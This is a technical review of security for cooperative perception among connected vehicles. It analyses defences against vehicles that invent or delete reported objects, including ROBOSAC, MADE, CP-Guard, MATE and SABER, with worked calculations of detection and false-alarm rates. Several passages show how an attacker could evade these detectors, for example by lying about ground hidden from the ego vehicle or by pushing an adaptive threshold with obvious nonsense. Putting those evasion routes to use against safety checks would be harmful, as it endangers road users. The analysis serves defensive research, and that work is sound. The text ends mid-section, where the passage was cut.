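For a lidar mounted 1.9 metres up, a car 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres away hides the ground behind it out to 47.5 metres. But if some pulses pass over the roof and hit a wall 40 metres away, ray tracing will label the whole stretch between the car and the wall visible. Visibility also depends on the height of the object the sensor is looking for. If a person 1.7 metres tall stands behind the car, 15 metres from the lidar, only their top 40 centimetres are visible. Roadside units have an advantage because they are mounted higher, and for a sensor 5 metres up, the same car hides the ground only out to 14.3 metres.

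False laser points make the overestimate worse. One false point behind the van is enough to extend the estimated view past it at that angle. An attacker can create such points from outside the vehicle by firing laser pulses at its lidar. When Hallyburton and colleagues added 100 to 150 false points to each point cloud, the precision of the classical methods (the share of the ground labelled visible that really is visible) fell by 18% to 60%.

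Their alternative is learned segmentation. The software divides the ground plan into cells and counts the laser points in each, and a neural network uses these counts to estimate the probability that each cell is visible. Applying a threshold, such as 0.7, turns the probabilities into a map of visible cells. The network can learn what a normal field of view looks like, so a few isolated points are less likely to mislead it. In simulated scenes like those used for training, it found 90% of the visible cells (recall), and 95% of the cells it marked as visible were correct (precision).

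In unfamiliar places, the network mostly errs by underestimating what a sensor could have seen. When Hallyburton and colleagues trained it on the simulator and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore, precision was 0.91 and recall 0.80. When they trained it on recordings from a small indoor robot, recall on nuScenes was 0.70. Training and testing with false points reduced that recall to 0.55, although precision stayed high at 0.97.

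The scores also reward the network for reproducing the classical algorithms' errors, because the "true" fields of view came from running those algorithms on clean data. Hallyburton and colleagues tested cells from about 0.3 to 2.5 metres wide. Even the smallest are rather coarse for the junction, where a difference of 25 centimetres determines whether C can see the person.

A partial safeguard is to run the network several times, each time with a different random part switched off, and measure how much the answers vary. For a network trained only on clean data, the answers varied much more when it received false points. The receiver can use this variation as a warning that the visibility estimate is unreliable, but not to correct the estimate.

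### What a wrong estimate costs an honest vehicle

In MATE, the trust estimator that Hallyburton and Pajic propose, an error in estimating what a participant could see can count as evidence against that participant. A central computer merges the objects that all participants report, then checks which of them each participant failed to report. An unreported object within the participant's estimated field of view counts against the participant or against the object. An unreported object outside that field of view has no effect.

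Hallyburton and Pajic note that earlier methods assumed a fixed circular field of view. Suppose a lorry hides six of the ten objects within 50 metres of an honest car. A method that assumes a 50-metre circle will record six omissions by that car in every frame. An attacker with a clear view who deletes one pedestrian produces only one omission per frame, so the honest car looks six times worse than the attacker.

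Underestimating the field of view is fairer to honest vehicles than overestimating it, but it makes attacks easier. If the estimate leaves out 30% of the visible ground, honest vehicles can't contradict a lie about that ground, and a sender can delete an object from it without penalty.

### Declaring what a sensor can see

A receiver can avoid some of this guesswork if senders describe their own view. In ETSI's Collective Perception Message, a sender that declares its sensors' fields of view can also state its confidence in detecting both objects and unoccupied ground within them. The "shadowingApplies" field indicates whether that confidence excludes the areas behind obstacles.

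If it does, the receiver can calculate those areas itself. It draws lines from the sensor's position past the outermost corners of each reported object and treats the area behind the object and between the lines as hidden, out to the sensor's maximum range. The sender can correct this with separate perception regions, for example where a radar detects a second vehicle behind the first.

The calculation depends on the receiver knowing about the obstacles. At the junction, the receiver can work out C's shadow region only if it has the van in its records, and a 25-centimetre error in the van's box can reverse the answer. ETSI's rules do not require every message to include every known object. A moving vehicle qualifies for inclusion when its position has changed enough, but a parked van that the sender has already reported qualifies again only after a set interval, so the receiver has to remember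 it. Senders describe their sensors in their first message and then only at intervals. After changing their identifier to protect privacy, they may leave the description out for a time.

A sender can detect an object in plain view and still leave it out of its message. Under ETSI's rules, it omits objects detected with too little certainty and may drop less valuable ones when the radio channel is busy. As a partial remedy, every message that lists objects also gives the total number the sender knows about, and a perception region can give the number inside it. If a region's count is one but the message lists no objects there, the receiver should not treat the region as empty.

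SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022) defines a comparable service for vehicles and roadside units, including a message structure and information elements that describe detected objects. Under either standard, a receiver without a usable declaration of the sender's view has to estimate that view from the sender's position and the obstacles the receiver knows about.

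However, all declarations come from the sender, and Hallyburton and Pajic point out that anyone who can falsify detections can also falsify a field of view. They don't analyse this attack, but expect it to cause disagreements that lower the attacker's trust score. That is plausible when a sender claims to cover more than it does, because its empty reports will contradict those of vehicles that really have a view. But a sender that claims to cover less can delete the pedestrian and declare the patch out of view without creating such a contradiction, so the receiver has nothing to count against it. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* excludes this behaviour from its threat model, on the grounds that it withholds information without supplying a false observation.

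The receiver can check a declaration by calculating the sender's view itself. It could catch C falsely claiming to detect the road through the middle of the van, or claiming a blocked view across an empty street. But C's line of sight passes so close to the van's corner that the receiver would have to know the van's outline to within a few centimetres to refute a claim that the view was clear or that it was blocked.

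## Measuring the disagreement and setting the alarm threshold

CAD measures conflict in square metres of ground. Several other defences work within intermediate fusion, where collaborators send feature grids, and they reduce the disagreement to a single score. If the score crosses a threshold, the software treats the sender as malicious. Most of these scores are computed without estimating what each sensor could have seen, so the threshold has to allow for blocked views as well as every other innocent cause of disagreement.

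### Scores based on the ego vehicle's own detections

The ego vehicle can run its detector twice, once on its own features and once on those features fused with other vehicles' data, and compare the results. Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, built the defence ROBOSAC on this comparison. ROBOSAC picks a random group of collaborators and produces one set of boxes without them, $Y_0$, and one with them, $Y_s$. Liu and colleagues describe its measure as the Jaccard similarity,

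$$J = \frac{|Y_0 \cap Y_s|}{|Y_0 \cup Y_s|},$$

which is the number of boxes that the two sets share, divided by the number of different boxes in both together. If the sets are similar enough, the ego vehicle uses the group's data. Otherwise it draws another group, and after a set number of failures it relies on its own sensors. (The original paper is inconsistent here. Its text defines the quantity as an overlap, but its pseudocode accepts a group when the quantity is small, as if it were a difference.)

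A single false object hardly changes $J$. Suppose the ego vehicle detects 20 cars on its own. A message that adds an invented pedestrian gives 20/21, or 0.95. An honest message that adds ten cars hidden from the ego vehicle gives 20/30, or 0.67, so it appears more suspicious than the false one.

Li and colleagues tested ROBOSAC against attacks that severely degrade the whole output. In one test, AP without a defense was 44.2%, compared with 64.1% for the ego vehicle alone. With so much damage, the exact threshold mattered little, and ROBOSAC found an acceptable group within its allotted draws in 87% to 100% of frames for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Li and colleagues assumed that an attack changes the output strongly, and they acknowledged that a subtler one might get through. Liu and colleagues later found that an error about one object rarely changes ROBOSAC's decision.

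The number of draws comes from a formula. If a share $\eta$ of the collaborators is malicious and the ego vehicle wants a group of $s$ honest ones with probability $p$, it needs

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\bigl(1-(1-\eta)^s\bigr)} \right\rceil$$

draws. This treats each pick as independent, although a group cannot contain the same vehicle twice. With five collaborators, two of them malicious, only one of the ten possible groups of three is clean. The formula prescribes 19 draws for a 99% chance of success, but the true chance is $1-0.9^{19}$, or 86%, which is also the success rate that the paper measured.

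Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, check each collaborator separately and give it two scores. The match loss pairs every box that the ego vehicle found alone with a box from the fused result, choosing the pairing with the lowest total loss. One pair contributes

$$\max(p - p',\,0) + \phi\,(1-\text{IoU}),$$

where $p$ is the detector's confidence without the collaborator, $p'$ its confidence with the collaborator, and $\phi$ a weight that the paper sets to 1. The software averages this over the ego vehicle's boxes in each object class and adds up the classes. If a box vanishes, its $p'$ and IoU are both zero.

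Averaging can give one serious error about the same match loss as many trivial ones. If a message deletes one of 20 cars, and the detector had given that car a confidence of 0.8, the match loss is 1.8/20, or 0.09. If an honest message shifts all 20 boxes slightly, so that each has an IoU of 0.9 with its original, the match loss is 0.10.

Since the average covers only what the ego vehicle found by itself, extra boxes barely raise the match loss. Unlike ROBOSAC's measure, it therefore does not penalise honest collaborators for seeing more than the ego vehicle. At the junction, however, the ego vehicle has no box on the patch behind the van, so B could invent a pedestrian there, or C could delete one, without raising the match loss.

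Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *CP-Guard*, compare maps instead of boxes. Their network gives every cell of a ground plan a probability for each class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. With $p_{ij}$ as the probability of class $j$ in cell $i$ from the ego vehicle alone, and $q_{ij}$ as the same probability after fusion, their "collaborative consistency loss" is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j \sum_i p_{ij}\,q_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j \sum_i (p_{ij}+q_{ij})},$$

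where the weights $w_j$ raise the influence of rare classes. Despite its name, the quantity measures similarity, and the text treats a group as malicious when it is 0.08 or lower. The paper gives its maximum as about 1, but the printed formula cannot exceed 1/2. When both maps are certain and identical, each relevant cell adds 1 to the upper sum and 2 to the lower one. Like ROBOSAC's measure, it falls when an honest collaborator fills in ground that the ego vehicle could not see.

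Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) add a version for boxes in *CP-uniGuard*. It rescales MADE's match loss to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts it from 1, so it has the same blind spot. They acknowledge that attackers who coordinate a false object in an area hidden from the ego vehicle may evade it, but under the formula, a single attacker could too.

### Scores based on features

MADE's other score, the reconstruction loss, can respond to changes in places where the ego vehicle has no boxes. The software fuses the ego vehicle's features with those of collaborator $i$ and subtracts the result without that collaborator, leaving a difference $R_i$. It then feeds $R_i$ to an autoencoder $A$, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. The score is the rebuilding error,

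$$\lVert R_i - A(R_i)\rVert_2.$$

Zhao and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on differences caused by honest messages, so it tends to reconstruct those caused by manipulated messages poorly. The score therefore measures how unusual a difference is, not whether it is false. It could be high for an honest view of a rare scene and low for a fake object that resembles an ordinary car.

LUCIA compares vehicles' features directly. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the software pools each grid (replaces blocks of cells with a summary), normalises it, and measures the L1 distance between every pair of vehicles:

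$$d_{ij} = \lVert P(F_i) - P(F_j)\rVert_1.$$

Larger distances lower a vehicle's trust score, which reduces the vehicle's weight in the fusion. Pooling blends a small object with its surroundings. In one test, Liu and colleagues replaced all the laser points that one vehicle had received from a car with points from bare ground, while the other vehicles' data still contained the car. LUCIA flagged the vehicle with the altered data only moderately more often than in ordinary scenes.

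A network can also learn the boundary between honest and manipulated features from examples of both. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, subtract the collaborator's features from the ego vehicle's and pass the difference, $F_{\text{ego}}-F_i$, to a classifier. During training they minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCC}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong labels. The second uses the centres of the honest and manipulated examples as reference points to make each group compact and push the two groups apart.

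The paper's assumption that honest pairs of vehicles produce differences close to zero is doubtful, because features depend on the viewing angle and a collaborator is most useful where its view differs from the ego vehicle's. The classifier's detection rate also depends on which attacks are in its training data. Against the faintest manipulations tested, it detected 57% of attacks made with FGSM, a simple one-step method, but 29% when Hu and colleagues left FGSM out of the training data.

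He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLST* that defences that use a single consistency score are fragile against several attackers, because similar false features can make one another look normal. They instead combine an overall feature comparison, local comparisons at several scales, and a comparison with the layout that the ego vehicle perceives. The local comparisons should dilute small objects less than the overall one does.

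### How MADE sets its threshold

A match loss of 0.09 is meaningless without knowing how high honest collaborators score. MADE learns this from a calibration set of honest data, with 2,800 pairs of results for the simulated dataset V2X-Sim and 1,000 for DAIR-V2X, which contains real recordings by a car and a roadside unit. If the calibration set has $n$ scores and a new message scores $S$, the software computes

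$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration scores} \ge S\}}{1+n}.$$

Suppose 27 of the 2,800 honest scores are at least as high as the new one. Then $\hat p$ is 28/2,801, or about 0.01. Statisticians call $\hat p$ a conformal p-value. If the new message is honest and arose under the same conditions as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 2,801. The chance that $\hat p$ is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores.

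MADE calculates one p-value for the match loss and one for the reconstruction loss, which gives an honest collaborator two chances to fail. To compensate, it applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. With a target rate $\alpha$, it flags the collaborator if both p-values are at or below $\alpha$, or if either one is at or below half of $\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 5%, the pairs (0.02, 0.60) and (0.04, 0.045) raise an alarm, but (0.03, 0.20) does not. If the two p-values are independent, an honest collaborator fails 5% of the time, compared with 9.75% if either value below 0.05 were enough. Both losses come from the same message, so the p-values may well be dependent, and in the worst case the false alarm rate could reach 7.5%.

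This limit applies to each check of one collaborator. If the ego vehicle checks three honest collaborators ten times a second, a 5% rate produces 1.5 false alarms per second on average. Researchers often use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the share of all alarms that are false. MADE runs the procedure separately for each collaborator, on that collaborator's two scores, so the procedure doesn't limit the share of accused vehicles that are honest.

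The limit also holds only if deployment conditions resemble calibration conditions. Zhao and colleagues calibrated MADE on V2X-Sim scenes with two or three vehicles and tested it on scenes with four. With a 5% target, MADE flagged 5.5% to 7.6% of honest collaborators, while the match loss alone flagged 12.4% to 15.0%. The 2,800 calibration pairs come from only eight scenes, so a street with an unfamiliar pattern of parked vans could shift the rate again, and the p-values would not show the change.

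Calibration on honest data puts no limit on missed attacks. In the V2X-Sim results, how many attacks MADE misses depends on the type of attack. The last column shows an all-knowing defender, which always removes the malicious collaborator and no others.

| Largest change to any feature value | Attackers detected | Honest collaborators flagged | AP, no defence | AP, MADE | AP, all-knowing defender |
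|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59.3% | 7.6% | 53.3% | 56.9% | 59.8% |
| 0.10 | 95.8% | 6.9% | 36.4% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| 0.20 | 94.7% | 5.5% | 22.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |

The paper's abstract reports the middle row, where MADE comes within 1.27 points of the all-knowing defender. Against the faintest attack, MADE misses four in ten attackers and the gap is 2.85 points, although this attack also does less damage.

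On DAIR-V2X, the gap to the all-knowing defender at the middle attack strength is only 0.28 points (59.15% against 59.43%), but software that rejected every message would have no gap at all. Each scene has just one collaborator, the roadside unit, which is malicious in the attack tests, so the all-knowing defender's 59.43% is what the car achieves alone.

The test without an attack is more informative. Accepting the roadside unit's honest data raises AP to 64.97%, but AP is only 60.58% with MADE running. MADE loses about four fifths of the benefit of collaboration, which suggests it often rejects the honest unit. The reconstruction loss seems to be the cause, since AP is 64.87% with the match loss alone. The paper gives false-positive rates only for V2X-Sim.

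Zhao and colleagues also tested a version that needs no calibration data. It compares the ego vehicle's match losses with those between the other vehicles and flags outliers. With one attacker on V2X-Sim, it reached an AP of 45.9%, below the 49.6% that the ego vehicle achieves alone. The full version also fell below that level, to 44.0%, when all three collaborators were malicious and coordinated their messages.

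### A threshold that moves

*CP-Guard* shows how a badly chosen threshold lowers accuracy, which it measures as the IoU between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over the classes. The ego vehicle scores 37.1% alone and 40.5% with only honest collaborators. Under attack, a threshold of 0.02 let the malicious messages through, and accuracy fell to 26.0%. Accuracy was 39.3% at a threshold of 0.08 but dropped to 37.5% at 0.15, because the ego vehicle had begun to reject honest collaborators as well.

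Hu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.08 by testing different values against one type of attack. Against another type, the same threshold gave 38.0%, barely better than no collaboration. For pedestrians, CP-Guard did slightly worse under all three attacks (20.5% to 20.8%) than the ego vehicle did alone (21.2%).

CP-uniGuard adjusts its threshold as it runs. It keeps two lists of recent similarity scores, one for groups that it judged honest and one for groups that it judged contaminated. From these it calculates a provisional threshold,

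$$\tilde\tau = \tfrac12\bigl(q_{1-\alpha}(\text{honest list}) + q_{\beta}(\text{contaminated list})\bigr),$$

where $q_{0.95}$ is the value that 95% of a list's scores do not exceed, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the target rates for false alarms and missed attacks. The working threshold then moves part of the way towards $\tilde\tau$. A group passes if its score is at or above the threshold. In the paper's tests the threshold settled at around 0.4 from a wide range of starting values.

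Hu and colleagues state a theorem that at least $1-\alpha$ of honest groups pass, but the printed proof does not establish it. The proof treats $q_{1-\alpha}$ as the value that only a share $\alpha$ of honest scores fall below, but a share $1-\alpha$ do. In a made-up example, honest scores are spread evenly from 0.5 to 0.9 and contaminated scores from 0.3 to 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would separate them perfectly. With $\alpha=\beta=5\%$, the two quantiles are 0.88 and 0.31, the threshold is 0.595, and about 24% of honest groups fail.

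The lists also contain the software's own verdicts, which may be wrong. In traffic without attackers, the contaminated list fills with false alarms. According to the paper, an attacker who knows the recent scores could keep each manipulation just within the accepted range, and every manipulation that succeeds enters the honest list.

Judging by the formula, an attacker could shift the threshold more easily by sending obvious nonsense. Suppose one malicious vehicle in the same example sends messages that score zero. CP-uniGuard catches it every time, but once these scores make up more than 5% of the contaminated list, the lower quantile drops from 0.31 to 0. The threshold moves towards 0.44, and 30% of the subtler attacks would then pass.

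### How often defences flag honest vehicles

Liu and colleagues also ran several defences, including MATE, on the unattacked OPV2V scenes in which they had counted missed cars, and recorded how often each defence flagged the randomly chosen vehicle. The defences produce different kinds of output, so the criterion for a flag differs between them.

| Defence | What counts as flagging the vehicle | Share of unattacked cases |
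|---|---|---|
| MATE | Its trust score is below a set threshold after ten frames | 12.9% (PointPillars), 19.7% (PIXOR) |
| LUCIA | It contributes less than 10% to the fusion in a frame | 31.7% and 36.6%, depending on the fusion method |
| MADE | Another honest vehicle marks it as malicious in a frame | 9.9% with both fusion methods |

The table's figures cannot be used to rank the defences, because the criteria and time periods differ. The data from a vehicle that meets LUCIA's criterion count for little, while the software excludes a vehicle that meets MADE's criterion from that frame. MATE produces one result per ten frames, and the others produce one per frame. Over ten frames, MADE would raise at least one alarm for about 10% of honest vehicles if it flagged the same ones throughout, but for 65% if its errors were independent from frame to frame.

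MADE's 9.9% is about twice the 5% target and above the rates in its original tests. The table covers only one vehicle per scene, and a defence is more likely to flag at least one honest participant when there are several. The paper gives no figure for CAD when there is no attack.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of cases are attacks, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

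$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

CAD's headline figures are a detection rate of 91.5% and a false-positive rate of 3%. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 cases include 100 attacks, of which CAD detects about 92. It also raises about 2,997 false alarms in the 99,900 honest cases, so only 3% of its alarms are for real attacks. The next table adds MADE, with the rates from the middle row of its V2X-Sim results.

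| How common attacks are (assumed) | Real alarms, CAD's rates | Real alarms, MADE's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.14% |

Detecting more attacks would barely change this. Even if CAD detected every attack, only 3.2% of its alarms would be real at one attack per 1,000 cases. For half of them to be real, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%.

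*CP-Guard+* reports rates that low in simulation. For the faintest attacks, its false-positive rate averages 0.07% and its detection rate is 82%. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, 54% of alarms would be real. The reported false-positive rates rise in steps of about 0.09 percentage points, which suggests that the test had around 1,170 honest cases and that each step is one false alarm. With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be 0.4%, in which case only 17% of alarms would be real.

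## Gathering evidence over time and from several witnesses

Repeating a check over several frames is one way to reach such low false-positive rates. Suppose a check has CAD's headline rates in every frame (91.5% detection, 3% false positives), and the software raises an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the check would still catch 77% of sustained attacks, and its false-positive rate would drop to 0.0027%. With one attack per 1,000 cases, 97% of alarms would be real, up from 3% with single-frame alarms.

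However, honest errors are not independent from frame to frame. If one false alarm in ten has a lasting cause, such as a blocked view that the software mistakes for a clear one, about 0.3% of honest cases look suspicious in all three frames. The share of alarms that are real then drops to 20%. Waiting filters out brief honest errors, but the software needs other evidence, usually from other witnesses, to tell a lasting honest error from a sustained lie.

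### Trust in vehicles and in objects

MATE, the estimator by Hallyburton and Pajic, keeps a trust score for every participant and every reported object. It assumes that the central computer merging the reports is honest, but it doesn't assume this of any participant, including the ego vehicle.

Each score is the mean of a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1. Its two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, act as running totals of good and bad evidence, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In every frame, each report or omission can add a piece of evidence with a value between 0 and 1.

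| What the participant does | Evidence about the object | Evidence about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the object | Value 1 | Value equal to the trust in the object |
| Omits it, although it is in the estimated field of view | Value 0 | Value equal to 1 minus the trust in the object |
| Omits it, and it is outside the estimated field of view | None | None |

A piece of evidence with value $v$ and weight $c$ adds $cv$ to $\alpha$ and $c(1-v)$ to $\beta$. For evidence about an object, the weight is the trust in the participant. For evidence about a participant, the weight is 1 minus the variance of the object's trust distribution, so objects with uncertain status count for less.

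In the junction example with a fourth vehicle, D, both B and D report the pedestrian. C does not, although MATE estimates that C's view is clear. Every score starts at 0.5, with $\alpha=\beta=1$. The two reports together add 1 to the pedestrian's $\alpha$, and C's omission adds 0.5 to the pedestrian's $\beta$, so trust in the pedestrian rises to 2/3.5, or 0.57. Trust in B and D then rises to 0.52, and trust in C falls to 0.48. C's next omission will carry slightly less weight, so the gap widens from frame to frame. Without D, B's report and C's omission would balance exactly, and all the scores would stay at 0.5 however long the vehicles waited.

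MATE adjusts this scheme in two ways. It can multiply negative evidence by a set factor, so that participants lose trust faster than they gain it. It also moves $\alpha$ and $\beta$ part of the way back to their starting values at each step, so old evidence fades. This fading matters when an attacker takes over a vehicle that has already built up a good record.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in three simulated intersection scenes with four participants each. When one participant invented stationary objects, using the trust scores in fusion removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added. When two of the four invented moving objects, using the scores removed 76% on average. In the third scene, the attacker deleted two objects. The merged picture hardly changed because other participants had detected the same objects, but trust in the attacker still fell quickly.

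According to the MATE paper, attackers who support each other's fakes would be harder to catch, and MATE cannot judge an object that only one participant observes. The paper also has no proof that MATE's scores converge, because an attack can begin at any time.

### Comparing each frame with earlier ones

Some defences use evidence from the recent past. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a single-frame comparison similar to MADE's with a check on motion. The software picks out boxes that the ego vehicle detected with low confidence or not at all. It links each one to the best-matching box in the previous frame and continues this chain backwards, by default over five past frames. An autoencoder trained on normal motion then reconstructs each sequence of positions. The motion score is the sum of the reconstruction errors, plus a fixed penalty for every box whose chain breaks.

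A fake that flickers or jumps about will score high. Against an attack aimed at the ego vehicle's blind areas, GCP's AP was 6 to 13 percentage points higher than that of four other defences, but against three standard attacks the improvement was less than one point.

But a fake pedestrian who stands still or walks at a steady pace has no odd motion for the autoencoder to reconstruct. A real pedestrian who has just stepped into B's view has no history, so they receive the same penalty as a new fake. And if C deletes a pedestrian whom nobody else reports, there is no box to start a chain from.

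*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new result with the last accepted one, using the same Jaccard similarity as ROBOSAC. Its defence, PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference), treats even the ego vehicle as untrusted, since somebody could fire laser pulses at its lidar. Honest results had a similarity of about 0.8 from one frame to the next, while attacked ones rarely exceeded 0.3. PRBI flags a result as suspicious if its similarity is below 0.35.

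It then splits the vehicles into two groups, with the most suspicious in one and the rest in the other. It fuses each group's data separately and compares both results with the reference. If a group passes, every member gets a credit. After $N$ rounds with $n$ vehicles, if vehicle $i$ has $\beta_i$ credits, PRBI estimates the number of attackers as

$$m = \log_2\frac{nN}{\sum_i \beta_i}.$$

The formula comes from random sampling. If a coin toss decides whether each vehicle joins a group, the chance that none of $k$ attackers joins is $2^{-k}$. So if a quarter of the possible credits were awarded, the estimate is two attackers. PRBI rounds $m$ down and puts that many vehicles in the suspicious group next time. If that is too few, an attacker remains in the other group, both groups fail, and $m$ rises; otherwise, the other group passes and $m$ falls.

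PRBI usually needs only two checks per frame, however many vehicles take part. If both groups fail in the first suspicious frame, it keeps splitting them until it finds a subset that passes. In tests with five vehicles, it averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It identified every attacker, typically within about four frames, and wrongly accused an honest vehicle in 6% of cases when two of the five were malicious. Finding the attackers took much longer in larger groups, about 100 frames for 15 vehicles and up to 500 for 20.

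Yu and colleagues prove that $m$ converges to the true number of attackers, but only under strong assumptions. The first frame must be clean. A group must fail whenever it contains an attacker and pass otherwise, and once $m$ is high enough, the suspicious group must contain every attacker. All the attackers must also be active in every attacked frame, because PRBI relies on attackers never earning a credit, and an idle attacker could earn one in a passing group.

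The clear gap between 0.8 and 0.3 also comes from broad attacks, which alter the shared features to damage the whole output. One of them cut AP from 80.7% to 17.0%, far below the 56.4% that a single vehicle achieves alone. As with ROBOSAC, a single invented pedestrian hardly lowers the similarity, so PRBI would not start its group checks, and the fake would become part of the next reference. The supplement to *All Vehicles Can Lie* treats such misses as acceptable because an attack with high similarity has not affected perception much. That is true of the average box, but a single false box may be directly in the car's path.

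### How correct reports hide a lie

A trust score that covers all of a vehicle's reports has a similar weakness. Suppose C deletes the pedestrian in every frame but correctly reports 19 cars. If each object counts equally, C's trust approaches 19/20, or 0.95. Waiting doesn't help, because the correct reports accumulate 19 times as fast as the false omissions. An honest vehicle that misses two of its 20 objects in each frame ends up at 0.90, below the attacker's score.

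*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* calls this evidence dilution and gives a formula for it. Let a pooled score start with totals $A_0$ and $B_0$, let the disputed object contribute $x$ good and $y$ bad evidence, and let each of $m$ unrelated blocks of reports contribute $b_+$ and $b_-$. Trust is then

$$\frac{A_0+x+m\,b_+}{A_0+B_0+x+y+m\,(b_++b_-)}.$$

If $b_+/(b_++b_-)$ for the unrelated reports is higher than the score would be without them, trust rises toward that ratio with every block, and the disputed object eventually has no influence.

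Punishing errors more harshly doesn't solve the problem, because it also penalizes honest vehicles. If bad evidence counts four times as much, the attacker's score in the example drops to 0.83, but the honest vehicle's score drops to 0.69. In the paper, quadrupling MATE's penalty in late fusion raised detection of attackers who invented one object from 11% to 36%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 32%.

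SABER, the estimator the paper proposes, keeps MATE's broad score and adds a second stage. This stage keeps a separate record for each participant-object pair, so correct reports about 19 cars can't offset a lie about a pedestrian.

### A cumulative sum, step by step

SABER first screens the pairs for errors that persist. For omissions, it keeps a sum that rises when the participant misses an object in its declared field of view and falls when the participant reports it:

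$$S_t = \max\{0,\; S_{t-1}+\ell_t\}, \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases}\ln(p_1/p_0) & \text{after a miss}\\ \ln\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{after a report.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_0$ is the miss rate of honest participants and $p_1$ a higher rate that would be suspicious. With $p_0$ = 0.1 and $p_1$ = 0.5, each miss adds 1.61 and each report subtracts 0.59. Suppose the threshold is 5.

| Frame | C deletes the pedestrian | C is honest, has a clear view and misses once | C is honest and its view is blocked, but the software counts it as clear |
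|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 3.22 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 4.83 | 1.02 | 4.83 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 0.43 | 6.44 |

The liar's sum crosses the threshold at the fourth consecutive miss, after 0.4 seconds at ten frames per second. The effect of the single honest miss soon fades. But the sum for the honest vehicle with the blocked view crosses the threshold as fast as the liar's, because it depends only on the misses and on the software's estimate of what C could see. A dark car that C's detector keeps missing would have the same effect.

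The sum can still cross the threshold when the attack is intermittent. If C deletes the pedestrian in every other frame, the sum crosses at the fifth miss, in the ninth frame. If C deletes the pedestrian in only one frame out of four, the three reports between misses cancel each miss and the sum never reaches the threshold, but a tracker is also less likely to drop the pedestrian.

Crossing the threshold triggers a closer examination, not yet an accusation. Even if its errors are independent, an honest vehicle that misses 10% of objects has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a given object in four consecutive frames. Tracking twenty objects at ten frames per second gives it 12,000 chances a minute to do so. SABER therefore sets its threshold using recordings of honest vehicles, so that only a chosen share of those recordings ever triggers the examination.

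### What the second stage does

When SABER examines a pair, it compares the participant's reports with a reference $q$, the trust that the object exists according to everyone else. This reference excludes the participant's own reports, whereas in MATE a liar's report raises trust in its own fake. When the paper's experiments included those reports in SABER's reference, detection of a deleted object fell from 90% to 6% at the same threshold, and detection of an invented one fell from 100% to zero.

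The consistency of a report is $q$ if the participant reports the object and $1-q$ if it omits it. The evidence has weight $\lambda|2q-1|$, where $\lambda$ is at least 1. If the other witnesses are evenly split, $q$ is 0.5 and the evidence has no weight. If they are nearly certain, the weight is close to $\lambda$. SABER also counts the contradictions that it stored during screening, so trust can fall as soon as the examination begins. The lowest pair score then caps the participant's overall trust.

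This second look does not help C, the honest vehicle whose view is blocked. B and D correctly report the pedestrian, so $q$ is high and C's omission looks like a serious contradiction. In the paper's tests, the declared fields of view came from MATE's visibility method, which tends to overestimate what a vehicle can see.

The tests used 688 cases from OPV2V, each with three to five participants and ten honest frames followed by ten attacked ones. For intermediate fusion, SABER decoded each sender's features separately to obtain boxes. The next table covers attacks on a single object. For intermediate fusion, these attacks used the data-fabrication method of Zhang and colleagues. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker has lower trust than a randomly chosen honest participant, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

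| Attack | Detection, MATE | Detection, SABER | False positives, MATE | False positives, SABER | AUC, MATE | AUC, SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, removed | 97.2% | 90.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 0.939 | 0.984 |
| Late fusion, invented | 11.4% | 100% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 0.531 | 0.958 |
| Intermediate fusion, removed | 94.7% | 85.9% | 26.0% | 1.3% | 0.872 | 0.963 |
| Intermediate fusion, invented | 34.3% | 87.6% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 0.629 | 0.966 |

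The largest gains in AUC are 0.427 in late fusion and 0.337 in intermediate fusion, both for invented objects. For removed objects, MATE detects more attackers, but it also flags 4 to 20 times as many honest participants.

SABER's detection of invented objects in late fusion depends heavily on how long the attack lasts. It detected 1% of attacks that lasted five frames, 27% of those that lasted seven, and all of those that lasted ten. The test cases also guaranteed that at least two honest participants had a view of every invented object throughout the attack. According to the paper, SABER may be unable to identify the liar when there is only one honest witness of equal standing, as at the junction. An attacker who keeps switching targets can also spread the evidence over many pairs.

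### What SABER's proofs require

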